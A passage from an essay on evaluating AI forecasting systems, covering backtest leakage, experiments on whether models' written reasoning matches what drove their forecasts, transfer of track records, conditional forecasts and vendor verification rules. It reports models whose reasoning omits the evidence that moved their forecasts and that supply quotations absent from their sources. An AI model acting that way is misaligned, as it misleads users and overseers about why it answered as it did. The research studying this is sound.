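| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.7% | 0.8% | 0.158 | 0.161 |

Checking removed most of the visible leaks and made the scores only slightly worse. The effect was much larger when the researchers asked Qwen to rank stocks as of December 1, 2019, by their returns over the next six months. With search alone, 73% of the influence on the rankings came from leaked claims, many of them about the pandemic. Checking cut that share to 12% and made the rankings clearly less accurate.

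The method can't remove later knowledge from the model. In one of the stock rankings, the checked system no longer mentioned Covid-19 but still put the vaccine maker Moderna first, citing its recovery in 2019. The ranking may have been based on that recovery, or it may have come from the model's knowledge of Moderna's later success, with the recovery given as an acceptable reason. Li and colleagues found signs of leakage even when the written reasoning contained none. *TEMPO* (2026) instead trains models to use only evidence from before the forecast date. This reduced leakage from 2–13% to 0.6–3.7%, but the later knowledge remains in those models too.

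Checking can also make a system look worse than it is. The researchers asked for a forecast of basketball player Kevin Durant's next yearly salary, as of a week before he signed a contract worth $41.06 million a year. The unchecked versions answered about $41 million, and at least two of them cited the contract. The checked version answered $29.5 million. But one of the unchecked versions also cited league rules, already public at the time, that allowed a salary of about $39.9 million, so an analyst using only information available then could have come much closer than the checked version did.

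### What a buyer can conclude from a backtest

Suppose a vendor tells the shipping manager that its system scored 0.10 on 5,000 past questions. With that many questions, the score is unlikely to be luck, but it could still be due to leakage. Unless the vendor can show how it kept later information out, she should treat 0.10 as the best score she might hope for and expect a worse one.

A bad backtest result is more informative than a good one. Leaks usually raise a system's score, so a system that can't beat a simple baseline in a backtest probably won't beat it on live questions. In the Financial Times backtest of interest rate forecasts, the AI only tied with the market. Any leak that got past the newspaper's controls would most likely have improved the AI's score, so the test gives no reason to prefer the AI to the market price.

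Backtests are more useful for comparing two versions of the same system, since many leaks will affect both. But a version that searches more thoroughly will find more pages that leak the answer, so a developer who keeps whichever version scores best may be selecting for the ability to find leaks.

The manager can ask the vendor for three things: the model's release date, the date each question opened, and the save date of each page the system read. If every question opened after the release, and the system read only pages saved before its forecast date, most of the leaks described here are impossible. She should also ask who wrote the questions and when, because the wording of a question written after the outcome can still reveal it. She should ask, too, whether the pages included human forecasts that the system could have copied.

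If the vendor can't answer, she can ask it to run the same system on 50 questions that are still open. Zhang and Stadie also recommend live tests wherever possible, because outcomes that don't exist yet can't leak. Fifty questions are too few to rank good forecasters, but they would probably expose a system whose Brier score rises from 0.11 to 0.24 once the leaks are gone.

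## Does a language model's written reasoning explain its forecast?

The language model gave the shipping manager a page of reasons and citations with its 30% forecast, so it looks easier to inspect than the pundit. She could use that page in three ways. She could read it as a report of what caused the model to answer 30%, which would tell her how the forecast should change if one of the facts were wrong. She could read it as an argument and check its facts and logic, regardless of how the model arrived at the number. Or she could treat good reasoning as a sign that the forecast is probably accurate.

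Trusting a language model's forecast and trusting its written reasoning as an explanation of that forecast require separate evidence. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) makes a similar point about language models that explain people's choices. A model may correctly predict a person's choice and write a plausible reason for it, but neither shows that the person chose for that reason.

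### Taking evidence away

Researchers can test whether a model's stated reasons caused its forecast by changing the evidence and checking whether the forecast and the reasoning change together. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues did this in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (July 2026) with Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a small model with 8 billion parameters that the company Eternis trained to forecast. Some of the researchers work at Eternis and the others at Goodfire, which builds tools for reading models' internal activity and benefits if written reasoning looks unreliable.

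The model received each question with a few news articles. It wrote out its reasoning, then a short answer and the probability that the answer was correct. The researchers removed one article at a time from 354 questions, which gave 1,303 comparisons, and ran the model three times on each version. In 460 comparisons, removing the article moved the average probability by more than 5 percentage points. In 107 of those (23%), the reasoning did not change.

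Because the model words its reasoning differently on every run, the researchers first measured how similar the wording was between runs that had all the articles. They counted the reasoning as unchanged if, after an article was removed, it was at least as similar to the reasoning from those runs as they were to each other. Across all the comparisons, the correlation between the size of the change in the forecast and the size of the change in the reasoning was only 0.22.

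If the manager's model worked this way, a news report about the union's strike fund might account for 10 of the 30 percentage points in its forecast, while the page of reasons discussed only automated cranes and past disputes. She couldn't find this out by reading the page.

The 23% is a rough figure. It depends on similarity of wording, and one changed sentence can matter a great deal but barely affect the score. Some of the forecasts may also have moved by chance. If the stated probability typically varies by 5 points from run to run, two averages of three runs will differ by more than 5 points about 22% of the time, even with the same evidence. In those cases there was no influence to disclose. In the other 77%, a change in wording doesn't prove that the written reasoning gave the right cause.

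### Planting a false article

For each of 489 questions, the researchers also added one misleading article, written by another language model, to the forecaster's evidence. They then checked whether the forecaster followed the article and whether it mentioned the article in its reasoning.

| | Mentioned the article | Did not mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the article | 397 | 12 |
| Resisted the article | 72 | 8 |

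A fabricated article misled the model on 409 questions, and the model failed to mention the article on only 12 of them (2.9%). A reader could therefore usually see which source to check. But the model had little ability to check sources itself, since it followed the fabricated article five times out of six.

The 2.9% figure slightly understates the undisclosed share, because a question counted as disclosed if the model mentioned the article in any of three runs. A user normally sees only one run, and the undisclosed share was 3.8% when each run was counted separately.

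Sarfati and colleagues warn that the 23% and the 2.9% are not directly comparable, because the first comes from comparing the wording of the reasoning and the second from looking for a mention of one article. The articles also differed in how much they stood out. One written to mislead is probably the most striking item in the prompt, while a real one often overlaps with the others. A model could reliably cite dramatic news and still use ordinary background information without mentioning it.

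### Reading the model's internal activity

While a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect a pattern in them. The researchers trained probes on activations from past questions to predict whether the model's answer would be correct, without changing the model.

The best probe was better calibrated than the model's own stated confidence. When the model's stated confidence was about 93%, its answers were right 70% of the time, and when it was 75%, they were right 44% of the time. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 9.3 percentage points for the model and 4.4 for the probe. But the probe was no better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, both the probe and the model assigned higher confidence to the right one about 76% of the time. Anyone who has the model's track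 record could correct most of its overconfidence without a probe.

The probe was more useful in the tests with removed and planted articles. Its reading moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 84% of the 1,792 cases, compared with 50% for guessing. In the 107 cases where the forecast changed but the reasoning did not, the probe's reading still matched the direction of the forecast 79% of the time. The model's activations therefore contained signs of a change that readers of its reasoning would have missed.

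Sarfati and colleagues overstate what their probe does by calling it a "lie detector." The probe shows that the model's confidence rose or fell, but not which article caused the change, and nothing in the experiment suggests that the model intended to deceive. Outsiders can use a probe only if the developer gives them access to the model's activations.

### Answering before reasoning

In another test, the researchers used a larger model from the same family, with 32 billion parameters. They let it read the question and the articles, then inserted an empty reasoning section so it had to answer immediately. They ran each question ten times this way and ten times normally.

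The immediate answer matched the model's usual answer 67% of the time on the main set of questions, and 56% and 64% of the time on two sets drawn from Al Jazeera's news coverage. Some mismatches would occur even between two sets of normal runs, because the answers vary by chance. The model's confidence was nearly the same with and without reasoning, and reasoning raised its accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points on the main set. When the immediate answer was wrong, the model corrected it after reasoning on 4% of questions and repeated it on 72%.

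On most questions, the model did not work out its answer through the steps it wrote. Those steps might still explain the answer accurately, just as a judge may reach a verdict during the trial and write an accurate opinion the following week. The model had already processed the articles before it wrote anything, and its reasoning might correctly identify the one that mattered.

The test also left out the effect of reasoning on the search for evidence, because the model was given its articles. A forecasting system with a search tool writes its own queries, and what it writes early on can determine which evidence it finds, even if further reasoning about that evidence changes little.

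### Larger models and harder questions

The leading commercial models are much larger than these two. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS (120 billion). The researchers, most of whom also work at Goodfire, used multiple-choice questions with known answers. They compared what a probe could detect at each point with what a second language model could work out by reading the text so far.

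On general-knowledge questions, the probe could often identify the model's final answer almost immediately. In 215 of 522 responses by DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence started at 90% or higher and never fell below that. One question asked what people had meant by the term "New World Order." The model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's reading stayed the same.

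On graduate-level science questions, by contrast, the probe and the reader became more accurate at about the same rate for DeepSeek-R1, which suggests that the model was working out the answer as it wrote. This also happened on some easier questions. On one about the programming language Python, the model started with an answer that was correct for an old version. When it took account of the newer version in the question, the text and the probe's output changed together.

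The researchers also compared DeepSeek-R1 with smaller models in its family, from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. On the same general-knowledge questions, the probe could identify the largest model's answer earliest. A more capable model's reasoning may therefore reveal less, because more questions are easy for it. Forecasting questions are unlike either kind, since nobody can recall the outcome of next month's strike talks or derive it step by step, so these results don't show how a frontier model arrives at a forecast of 30%.

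Li and colleagues told nine larger models to ignore everything they knew from after 2022. Three of the models, including GPT-5.1, had special training in step-by-step reasoning, and 98.8% of their reasoning avoided later events, compared with 98.2% for the other six. Yet their Brier scores were 0.097 better on questions that had resolved before their training data ended than on later ones, while the other models' scores were only 0.067 better. Part of both differences may come from harder questions in the later set, but avoiding later events more often in written reasoning did not mean that a model was using less hidden knowledge.

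### Deleting the passages a model cites

*SAE-Audit* (Shen, November 2026) tested explanations from two recent commercial models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra. Shen gave the models the plans for 250 clinical trials and had them estimate the probability that each trial would finish rather than end early, quoting up to five passages as evidence. Shen then deleted the quoted passages, asked again, and compared the effect on the forecasts with the effect of deleting random passages of the same number and length.

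Deleting the passages the models had quoted as evidence moved DeepSeek's forecasts only 1.4 times as much as deleting random text, and GPT's only 1.2 times as much. If those passages had produced the forecasts, deleting them should have changed the forecasts much more. In 37% of trials, DeepSeek gave exactly the same probability after all the evidence it had cited was deleted.

Some of those forecasts may have stayed the same because the plan repeated the deleted fact elsewhere. But Shen ran the same test on his own simple formula, which adds up points for concepts it detects in the plan, such as a requirement for laboratory confirmation of cancer. The formula could also find a concept in more than one place, yet deleting the passages it cited had 2.6 times the effect of deleting random ones. Shen is promoting this formula, so he had a reason to want the language models to do badly. But they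 did as well as the formula in his second task, estimating how many participants a trial would have, where all three methods had ratios between 1.8 and 1.9. How well a model's cited evidence explains its forecast can therefore depend on the type of question.

The commercial models were also poor at forecasting whether trials would finish, scoring 61% and 63% on a measure where guessing scores 50%. Shen's formula scored 65%. We don't know whether the models would cite their evidence more faithfully on questions they forecast well.

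### People misreport causes too

The superforecaster's paragraph has the same weakness. Besides the experiments that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed, Wang cites research in which experimenters secretly altered the outcomes of people's choices, and the people still gave convincing reasons for the altered outcomes.

However, a language model is much easier to test than a person, who can't forget an article on request. Researchers can run the model again without one article, and it will have no memory of that article.

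*Position* (2026) describes a version of this test that doesn't require access to the model's activations. The tester changes the factor listed as decisive in the model's reasoning and checks whether the answer changes as the reasoning implies. If the crane dispute was listed as the main risk, the manager could start a new conversation and tell the model to assume the dispute has been settled. If the forecast is still 30% after several tries, the dispute probably contributed little to the original forecast.

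### Checking the argument

An argument can be useful even if the model didn't use it to produce its forecast. Suppose the model writes that two of the last five strike threats closed the port, and links to the port authority's records. The manager can check this and compare it with all four of her forecasts.

She does have to open the links. Shen asked language models for word-for-word quotations, but 16% to 19% of those they supplied did not appear in the trial plans. A genuine link may also lead to a false story, and a model can readily accept one, as it did with the planted articles. How convincing an argument feels is a poor guide to whether it is right. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) found that model-written arguments could make the same wrong answer seem either more or less plausible.

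Checking a model's written reasoning can expose a bad argument, but it seldom confirms a particular probability. The facts might all be correct and fit 20% as well as 30%. A reader who finds an error can't tell how far to move the forecast, because the false claim may not have affected it. She could correct the claim and run the model again, or make her own estimate from the facts she has verified.

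### Reasoning quality as a sign of accuracy

In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether good reasons go with good forecasts. They used 55,463 explanations by human forecasters in the Good Judgment Project. They had a language model search each one for 60 patterns, such as extreme confidence or the use of past frequencies, and combined the results into a score with a statistical formula. Several of the researchers work at the Forecasting Research Institute, and one also works at Good Judgment Inc.

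The score had a correlation of 0.19 with the accuracy of a single forecast and 0.51 with a forecaster's accuracy over a season. If scores and accuracy follow bell curves, the higher-scoring of two forecasts would be more accurate about 56% of the time, and the higher-scoring of two forecasters about 67%. The score was better at identifying bad forecasts than good ones, because accuracy rose steeply with the score within the lowest-scoring third of forecasts but hardly at all above that. Past accuracy had a correlation of 0.70 with forecasters' accuracy in the next season, compared with 0.55 for the explanations.

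On a smaller set of explanations, human readers' ratings correlated less with the accuracy of individual forecasts (0.07) than the automated score did (0.23). Readers gave higher ratings to longer explanations, although length had almost no relation to accuracy.

These results may not carry over to language models. A person who mentions how often strike threats have closed a port has probably looked it up, and people who take that care tend to forecast well. But a language model can write in that style whenever it is instructed to.

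The most direct evidence about models comes from Prophet Arena, a live test based on events from the prediction market Kalshi. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) had a language model grade the reasoning of five forecasting models from 1 to 5. The grades covered choice of sources, use of evidence, synthesis, treatment of uncertainty, and whether the forecast followed from the reasoning.

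| Model | Reasoning grade (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.88 | 0.184 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.57 | 0.197 |
| Grok 4 | 3.48 | 0.189 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.41 | 0.194 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.68 | 0.219 |

The models with the highest and lowest grades for reasoning also made the best and worst forecasts, respectively. The middle three ranked in a different order on reasoning than on forecasting, but their reasoning grades were within 0.16 of one another. When people graded 170 of the same predictions, their average grades differed from the automated ones by up to half a point, so those small gaps mean little. With only five models, even the overall agreement could be luck, since two random rankings would match at least this well about 12% of the time.

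The grades varied most on synthesis, where GPT-5 got 4.14 and Llama 4 Scout 2.29. The manager can also look for poor synthesis. If a system lists good sources but never weighs them against one another, or calls a strike unlikely and then gives it a 70% chance, she has some reason to discard the forecast. If two systems both give sensible reasoning, their past forecasting scores are a better way to choose between them.

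## Does a good record carry over to new kinds of question?

When the shipping manager chooses a forecaster by past scores, she assumes that someone who was accurate on past questions will also be accurate on hers. This is reasonable if her question is of the same kind, but otherwise even a long record that isn't due to luck or leaks may be poor evidence about the forecast she is buying.

### Mortgage ratings before 2008

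A credit rating is a forecast of whether a borrower will repay. Moody's began rating railroad bonds in 1909, and by 2000 investors had decades of evidence that companies rated AAA, the top grade, almost never defaulted. The rating agencies then gave the same grades to new products made from home loans. A mortgage-backed security pays investors from the repayments on thousands of mortgages. A collateralized debt obligation, or CDO, often pools many of these securities and is sold in slices called tranches. The bottom tranches absorb the first losses, so the top ones lose money only if many of the securities fail. Between 2000 and 2007 Moody's rated $4.7 trillion of mortgage-backed securities and $736 billion of CDOs, according to *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*, a staff report for the official American inquiry, the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission.

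Standard & Poor's (S&P), another large agency, estimated that an AAA-rated CDO had a 0.12% chance of defaulting within five years. According to S&P figures that Nate Silver cites in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), about 28% of them defaulted, more than 200 times the predicted rate. But deHaan (2016), in *Financial Crisis and Corporate Credit Ratings*, found that the agencies' ratings of companies, which was their older work, performed no worse after the crisis and may have improved.

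The safety of the new products depended on how likely the securities in a pool were to fail together, which the old record had hardly tested. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the agencies believed that if one security in a pool went bad, the next had only a very small chance of going bad at the same time. Suppose a pool contains ten securities, each with a 5% chance of failing, and the top tranche loses money if four or more fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of this is about 0.1%. Now suppose house prices have a 10% chance of falling nationwide, and each security has a 40% chance of failing if they fall and a 1.1% chance if they don't. Each security's overall chance of failing is still about 5%, but even if the failures are otherwise independent, the top tranche now has about a 6% chance of losing money.

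| | Chance that a given security fails | Chance that the top tranche loses money |
|---|---|---|
| Failures are independent | 5% | 0.1% |
| Failures depend on house prices | 5% | 6.2% |

A rating agency could be right about every security in the pool and still underestimate the risk to the top tranche by a factor of 60. Mallard (2014), summarizing MacKenzie's *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge* (2011), writes that the agencies had borrowed their techniques from the rating of simpler products. They also had little data on risky mortgages, and none from a period of falling house prices, according to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a US Senate subcommittee report.

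Early results did not expose the problem. In *Testimony of Raymond W. McDaniel*, the head of Moody's told the Senate that the 2006 loans had performed as expected for several months, much like similar loans during the recessions of 2000 and 2001. But house prices had kept rising in those years, so the comparison didn't show how the loans would perform when prices fell.

The agencies also had a motive to give high ratings, because the sellers of the securities paid for the ratings and could choose among agencies. *Credit Rating Crisis* (2009) found that tranches with only one rating were more likely to be downgraded later, which suggests that some sellers had shopped for the best rating. But more than 80% of tranches had two or three ratings, so shopping can't be the whole explanation. The study attributes much of the ratings' failure to models that didn't account for how a weak economy makes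 many borrowers default together.

### From yes-or-no questions to amounts

After asking whether a strike will close the port, the manager may want to know how many days her cargo would be late. Good Judgment, which sells such forecasts, says in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that most of its client work involves amounts or more than two possible outcomes. ForecastBench has tested only yes-or-no questions, though the Forecasting Research Institute planned to add questions about ranges in fall 2026.

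Researchers at the institute have found that skill at yes-or-no questions doesn't always carry over to forecasting ranges. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) asked about 28 language models to forecast quantities by giving five values. The outcome was supposed to have a 10% chance of falling below the lowest value and a 90% chance of falling below the highest. The paper's scoring rule works like a Brier score averaged over every possible cutoff, so a wildly high top value greatly worsens a model's score. A single yes-or-no question, such as whether cases will exceed 1,000, can leave that error undetected.

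One test gave models the first 12 weeks of case counts from 1,339 American measles outbreaks that occurred before the vaccine. More capable models did better at forecasting two weeks ahead, with a correlation of 0.64 between general capability and accuracy. At 20 weeks, more capable models tended to do worse, with a correlation of −0.41. In a strategy game, the correlation was 0.45 on yes-or-no questions but −0.42 on questions that asked for a range at the longest forecasting distance.

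The more capable models were better at detecting rapid growth, and they extended it further. This helped until the growth stopped. In simulated epidemics that grew faster and faster before collapsing, the correlation was −0.62. With steady growth followed by a similar drop, it was 0.61. When Claude Opus 4.6 forecast Brazilian prices during the hyperinflation of the 1980s, it wrote that a currency reform could stop the inflation but followed the trend anyway. Its middle estimate was about seven million times too high.

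These tests were harder than ordinary use in some ways. The models mostly received unlabeled numbers and couldn't search for news, and developers have released stronger models since. When Merrill and colleagues revealed that one set of numbers was Covid-19 cases and gave the country and starting date, more capable models did better again. But naming the country and period made no difference for hyperinflation, even though the models recognized the crisis 46 out of 48 times when asked directly. A line of ships outside a closed port can also grow quickly and then clear once a strike ends, so the manager should ask for a record of a system's past ranges before she trusts its estimate of the delay.

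### Forecasts that depend on an "if"

A conditional forecast is the probability of one event given that another happens. The manager might ask how likely her cargo is to arrive more than a week late if a strike closes the port. Nobody can score the answer unless the port closes. If conditions like this come true 30% of the time, a vendor needs to make about 1,000 conditional forecasts to get 300 that can be scored.

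Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions around late 2025 and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The systems seemed not to fully understand the idea of a condition. As of November 2026, the experts he had spoken to still rated AI systems below top superforecasters on conditional questions and wouldn't guess whether they were better or worse than an average smart person. The experts expected gradual improvement and were preparing a new test, with results due in a few months. Until then, even an excellent record on ordinary questions doesn't tell a buyer how well a system handles conditional ones.

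### What would happen if she acted?

Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead someone who is choosing what to do. Alexander's example is a question asked in 2025: if the Democrats win the 2026 election, is the economy more likely to be bad in 2027? The answer could be yes because a bad economy helps the opposition win and then continues into the next year. This table uses invented numbers to show how that works.

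| Economy in 2026 | Chance | Chance that Democrats win | Chance of a bad economy in 2027, whoever wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 50% | 80% | 70% |
| Good | 50% | 40% | 10% |

Out of 100 such elections, Democrats would win 60, and in 40 of those the economy would already be bad. A bad economy would follow 30 of the 60 Democratic victories, or 50%. Republicans would win the other 40, and a bad economy would follow 10 of them, or 25%. The correct conditional forecasts are 50% and 25%, although the winner has no effect on the economy in this example. A forecaster could score extremely well on such questions, and a voter who used the forecasts to choose a party would still be making a mistake.

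One remedy is to forecast each row of the table separately. Within each row, the chance of a bad economy is the same whoever wins, so the apparent effect of the election disappears. Experts told Alexander that an AI can do this for many background conditions at once. Ten yes-or-no conditions give 1,024 combinations, far too many for a person but manageable for a program. The method still fails if the list omits an important common cause. According to Alexander, at least one company already does something like this, but no study has measured how well it works.

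FutureSearch, which sells forecasts, gives an example in *Introducing Decision Forecasts*. It asked Claude Opus 5 for the chance that AI would cause more than $1 billion in damage, with and without an American law pausing the training of advanced AI. The model answered 62% with the law and 8% without it. It gave the law only a 1.5% chance of passing in time and reasoned that Congress would probably pass it only after some great shock, so the model was not predicting that the law would cause the damage.

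To solve this problem, FutureSearch tells the model to imagine advising the person who is about to decide, and to forecast the result of each option separately. This requires a single person who decides soon, provides the relevant facts and can't easily reverse the decision. The manager's choice about rerouting roughly meets these conditions. But FutureSearch gives no scores for its causal forecasts. As evidence that they are good, it offers its system's record on ordinary questions and its own reading of the system's reasoning.

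Knowing what will happen and knowing how to change it can be separate skills. *Forecasts are not enough*, a post by a forecaster, compares two people asked when Chile will next have an earthquake above magnitude 8. Someone who counts the large earthquakes of the past century may forecast better than a geologist who understands the causes but doesn't know the dates. An insurer should prefer the person who counts, but anyone who wanted to make earthquakes less frequent should ask the geologist. Similarly, a forecaster may have a good record on strikes just from knowing how often threats lead to one, while a labor mediator with no forecasting record may know what would prevent a particular strike.

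### Replaying history in a game

To score a causal forecast, researchers need to know what happened after a decision and what would have happened without it. History provides only one of these, but a computer game can provide both. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, a strategy game in which rival civilizations build cities, develop technologies and fight wars. Programs play every side.

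The researchers stopped 11 games at turn 60 and gave language models a report on each, with maps and tables of every civilization's money, cities and technologies. The models then forecast events up to turn 270, such as whether one civilization would have more than 25 cities at turn 240. To test causal forecasts, the researchers copied a saved game, changed one thing in it and let the copy run. In one pilot they changed a civilization's government to a republic, and in another they gave it 500 gold.

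All nine models in the pilots forecast the changed games slightly better, on average, when they were told about the change, but their forecasts could still be poor. Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.169 on ordinary forecasts and 0.165 when the question included a meaningless condition, so conditional wording alone did not make its forecasts worse. When the condition was the switch to a republic, its score was 0.360, which is worse than answering 50% every time. Lee and colleagues describe these pilots as demonstrations, and they scored each forecast against a single run of the game, so luck affected the results. They propose running each version many times to measure how often an event happens with and without the change.

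Skill in Freeciv may not carry over to the world outside it, because the game's computer players follow fixed rules, while people such as union leaders learn and bluff. Across 30 models, the rank correlation between yes-or-no scores in the game and scores on ForecastBench's dataset questions was 0.43. It was 0.63 for game forecasts 30 turns ahead but only 0.17 for those 150 turns ahead, which could easily be due to chance. Alexander hopes only that AI systems lose about as much accuracy in the world as in the game when they move from ordinary to causal questions, even if the world is harder to forecast, but nobody has tested this.

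### Questions that nobody can score in time

A forecast for 2100 can't be scored while it is still useful. In 2021, Ezra Karger, Joshua Monrad, Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock proposed a substitute called reciprocal scoring. The organizers divide skilled forecasters into groups that can't communicate with each other. They ask the members of each group to predict another group's median forecast, and pay them according to how close they get. Someone who expects the other group to investigate carefully and end up near the truth should do the same. When the researchers tried this on questions whose answers later became known, forecasters paid this way were about as accurate as those paid for accuracy.

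Reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting another group's answer, fails when a forecaster knows something that the others don't. Suppose she finds good evidence that a disaster has a 10% chance, but she expects the other group to say 1%. She will earn more by answering 1%, so the organizers will see close agreement and never learn about her evidence. The method therefore can't correct a mistake that most skilled forecasters share.

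In a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants to predict other people's forecasts. Superforecasters put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1%, and experts at 6%. The institute found that in both groups, people who better predicted others' forecasts gave lower estimates of the risk. They may have had better judgment, or just a better sense of what most people believed.

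The tournament also included questions about the near future. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. Their short-term scores therefore give no reason to prefer 1% to 6%. Even if one group had done better, preferring its long-term forecast on that basis would mean assuming that skill over three years carries over to eight decades.

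Another approach connects the distant question to nearer ones. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to find near-term events that would most change their estimates of the risk from AI. The interviews produced 75 questions. Researchers can score forecasts of the nearer events, and readers can see what would change a forecaster's mind. But nobody can score a forecaster's judgment of how much each event should change the estimate for 2100.

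### Forecasting the progress of AI

Forecasts of AI progress resolve quickly, and people with excellent records have often done badly on them. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by the end of the year. In November, AI was used to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems.

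Specialists have made the same mistake. In *Hurtling through 2026*, Cotra (2026) reviews predictions she made about AI in January. By early March, her forecast of the length of software tasks AI could complete already looked clearly too cautious. The AI Futures Project, whose AI 2027 scenario many people had considered extreme, also wrote in 2026 that AI had progressed faster in programming than it expected.

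A likely reason is that superforecasters like to start from how often similar things have happened, which works badly here. Mathematicians had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis for more than 160 years, so the past frequency suggested a very low chance of a proof in 2026. But AI could not do advanced mathematics in those years. Sempere (2023) had already warned, in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, that excellent forecasters are an imperfect fit for long-term questions. The Millennium Prize forecast suggests that the same can be true of questions only a few months ahead, if the subject changes quickly enough.

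According to Alexander, some experts reply that nothing is wrong with the forecasters' methods. A sound method can miss several times in a row if the questions are few and depend on the same thing. If one model is unexpectedly capable, forecasts about mathematics, programming and company revenue can all turn out too low, which is closer to one mistake than three. Events with a 5% chance also happen one time in 20. If a better forecast for the Millennium Prize problem would have been 30% rather than 5%, it would have given the proof six times the probability, but the proof is still only one event.

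The reply is weaker when forecasts are too low for several years in a row. Suppose each year's forecast is the middle of what a well-informed person would expect, so that progress has an even chance of beating it. If the years are independent, the chance of guessing too low five years running is 1 in 32, or about 3%. If each year instead has an 80% chance of going the same way as the year before, the chance is 0.5 × 0.8⁴, or about 20%, so bad luck is a plausible explanation. But forecasters who know that fast years tend to follow fast years should raise their forecasts after the first one or two, so the method becomes harder to defend as the streak continues.

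A buyer can't safely correct for this by expecting faster progress than every forecast. The AI 2027 scenario's predictions for 2025, for example, were too high. Six years after a survey of 352 AI scientists, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged their predictions about 32 milestones "just right" overall.

People who foresaw fast AI progress may not keep their advantage. Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that they earned their records on technical questions, often by extending a steady trend that others found too strange to believe. Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 story *What 2026 Looks Like* correctly predicted chatbots that write out their reasoning and then act as agents, but most of its predictions about politics and culture failed. Nardo expects AI's development to depend increasingly on politics and the economy, where these forecasters have a worse record.

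### Forecasts that change what they predict

Forecasts in a tournament rarely affect the outcome because few people act on them, but the credit rating agencies' forecasts did affect it. Their AAA ratings helped create a large market for mortgage securities. In 2006 S&P studied 639,981 loans and found that borrowers who had taken a second loan alongside their mortgage were 43% more likely to default, contrary to what it had assumed. It demanded more protection in new securities but did not change its existing ratings, which helped keep the market going through the end of the year, according to *How Rating Firms' Calls Fueled Subprime Mess*. When the agencies began downgrading securities in large numbers in July 2007, prices plunged and the market collapsed. The Senate report treats the downgrades as a cause.

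A forecast can also prevent the event it predicts. Suppose the port strike has a 60% chance if nobody publishes a forecast, but a published forecast alarms customers and pushes the two sides toward a deal. If each 10 points in the published forecast lower the chance of a strike by 3 points, then

Chance of a strike = 60% − 0.3 × published forecast

A forecaster who publishes 60% lowers the chance to 42%, and so has a worse expected score even though the forecast did some good. The only forecast that stays correct once published is about 46%. A forecaster who has always worked for small audiences has no practice finding that number. The same problem could arise if thousands of shippers consulted one AI system and all left the port together, even if the system had been accurate when few people used it.

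Past scores are also weak evidence about any forecaster, human or machine, that behaves differently when the stakes are higher.

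## What would verifying an AI forecasting system require?

Suppose the shipping manager's company wants to buy several hundred AI forecasts a year. The vendor's published scores may come from different questions or an older version of its system, and the vendor may have left out its failures. Before signing a contract, the company could ask the vendor to build a new track record under rules that the vendor doesn't control. This test would need six rules.

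| Rule | Failure it catches | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The company or a third party chooses the questions | Questions that are easy or unlike the company's own | Staff time |
| The vendor locks in its forecasts before anyone knows the outcomes | Forecasts altered or invented later | Very little |
| Every forecast counts | Missing failures | Keeping a complete list and policing duplicate entries |
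| An independent judge settles the outcomes | Doubtful cases decided in the vendor's favor | Fees and delay |
| Each forecast carries a version number, and updates trigger a new test | A new system borrowing an old one's record | Running two versions at once |
| Scores appear beside a baseline, with margins of error | Luck, or copying a market price | Hundreds of questions |

### Choosing questions and locking in forecasts

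The test questions should resemble the ones the company will later pay for. A public benchmark would save the company from writing its own questions, but may test something else. Paleka and colleagues reproduce a count of 6,402 ForecastBench questions, half of which came from a single database of armed conflicts. A system could do well on those and still do poorly on questions about ports.

ForecastBench, created by Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2024), is a better model for running the test. It uses only questions with no known answer when forecasters submit. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*, each round's 500 questions become available at midnight on the day the forecasts are due, and each team uploads its answers to a folder set up by the institute. This prevents the vendor from choosing the questions and leaves the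 record of its forecasts with the institute.

Records can change even when a third party keeps them, as happened to the database of stock analysts' picks mentioned earlier. *Rewriting History* (Ljungqvist, Malloy and Marston, 2009) compared seven copies of the database, downloaded between 2000 and 2007, and found that between 1.6% and 21.7% of matching records differed from one copy to another. Someone had altered recommendations, added and deleted records, and removed analysts' names. The changes were related to the analysts' reputations and the size of their firms, and affected estimates of whether an analyst's skill lasts. Overcoming Bias cites this as an argument for betting markets, because a bettor who would lose from an altered record will complain loudly.

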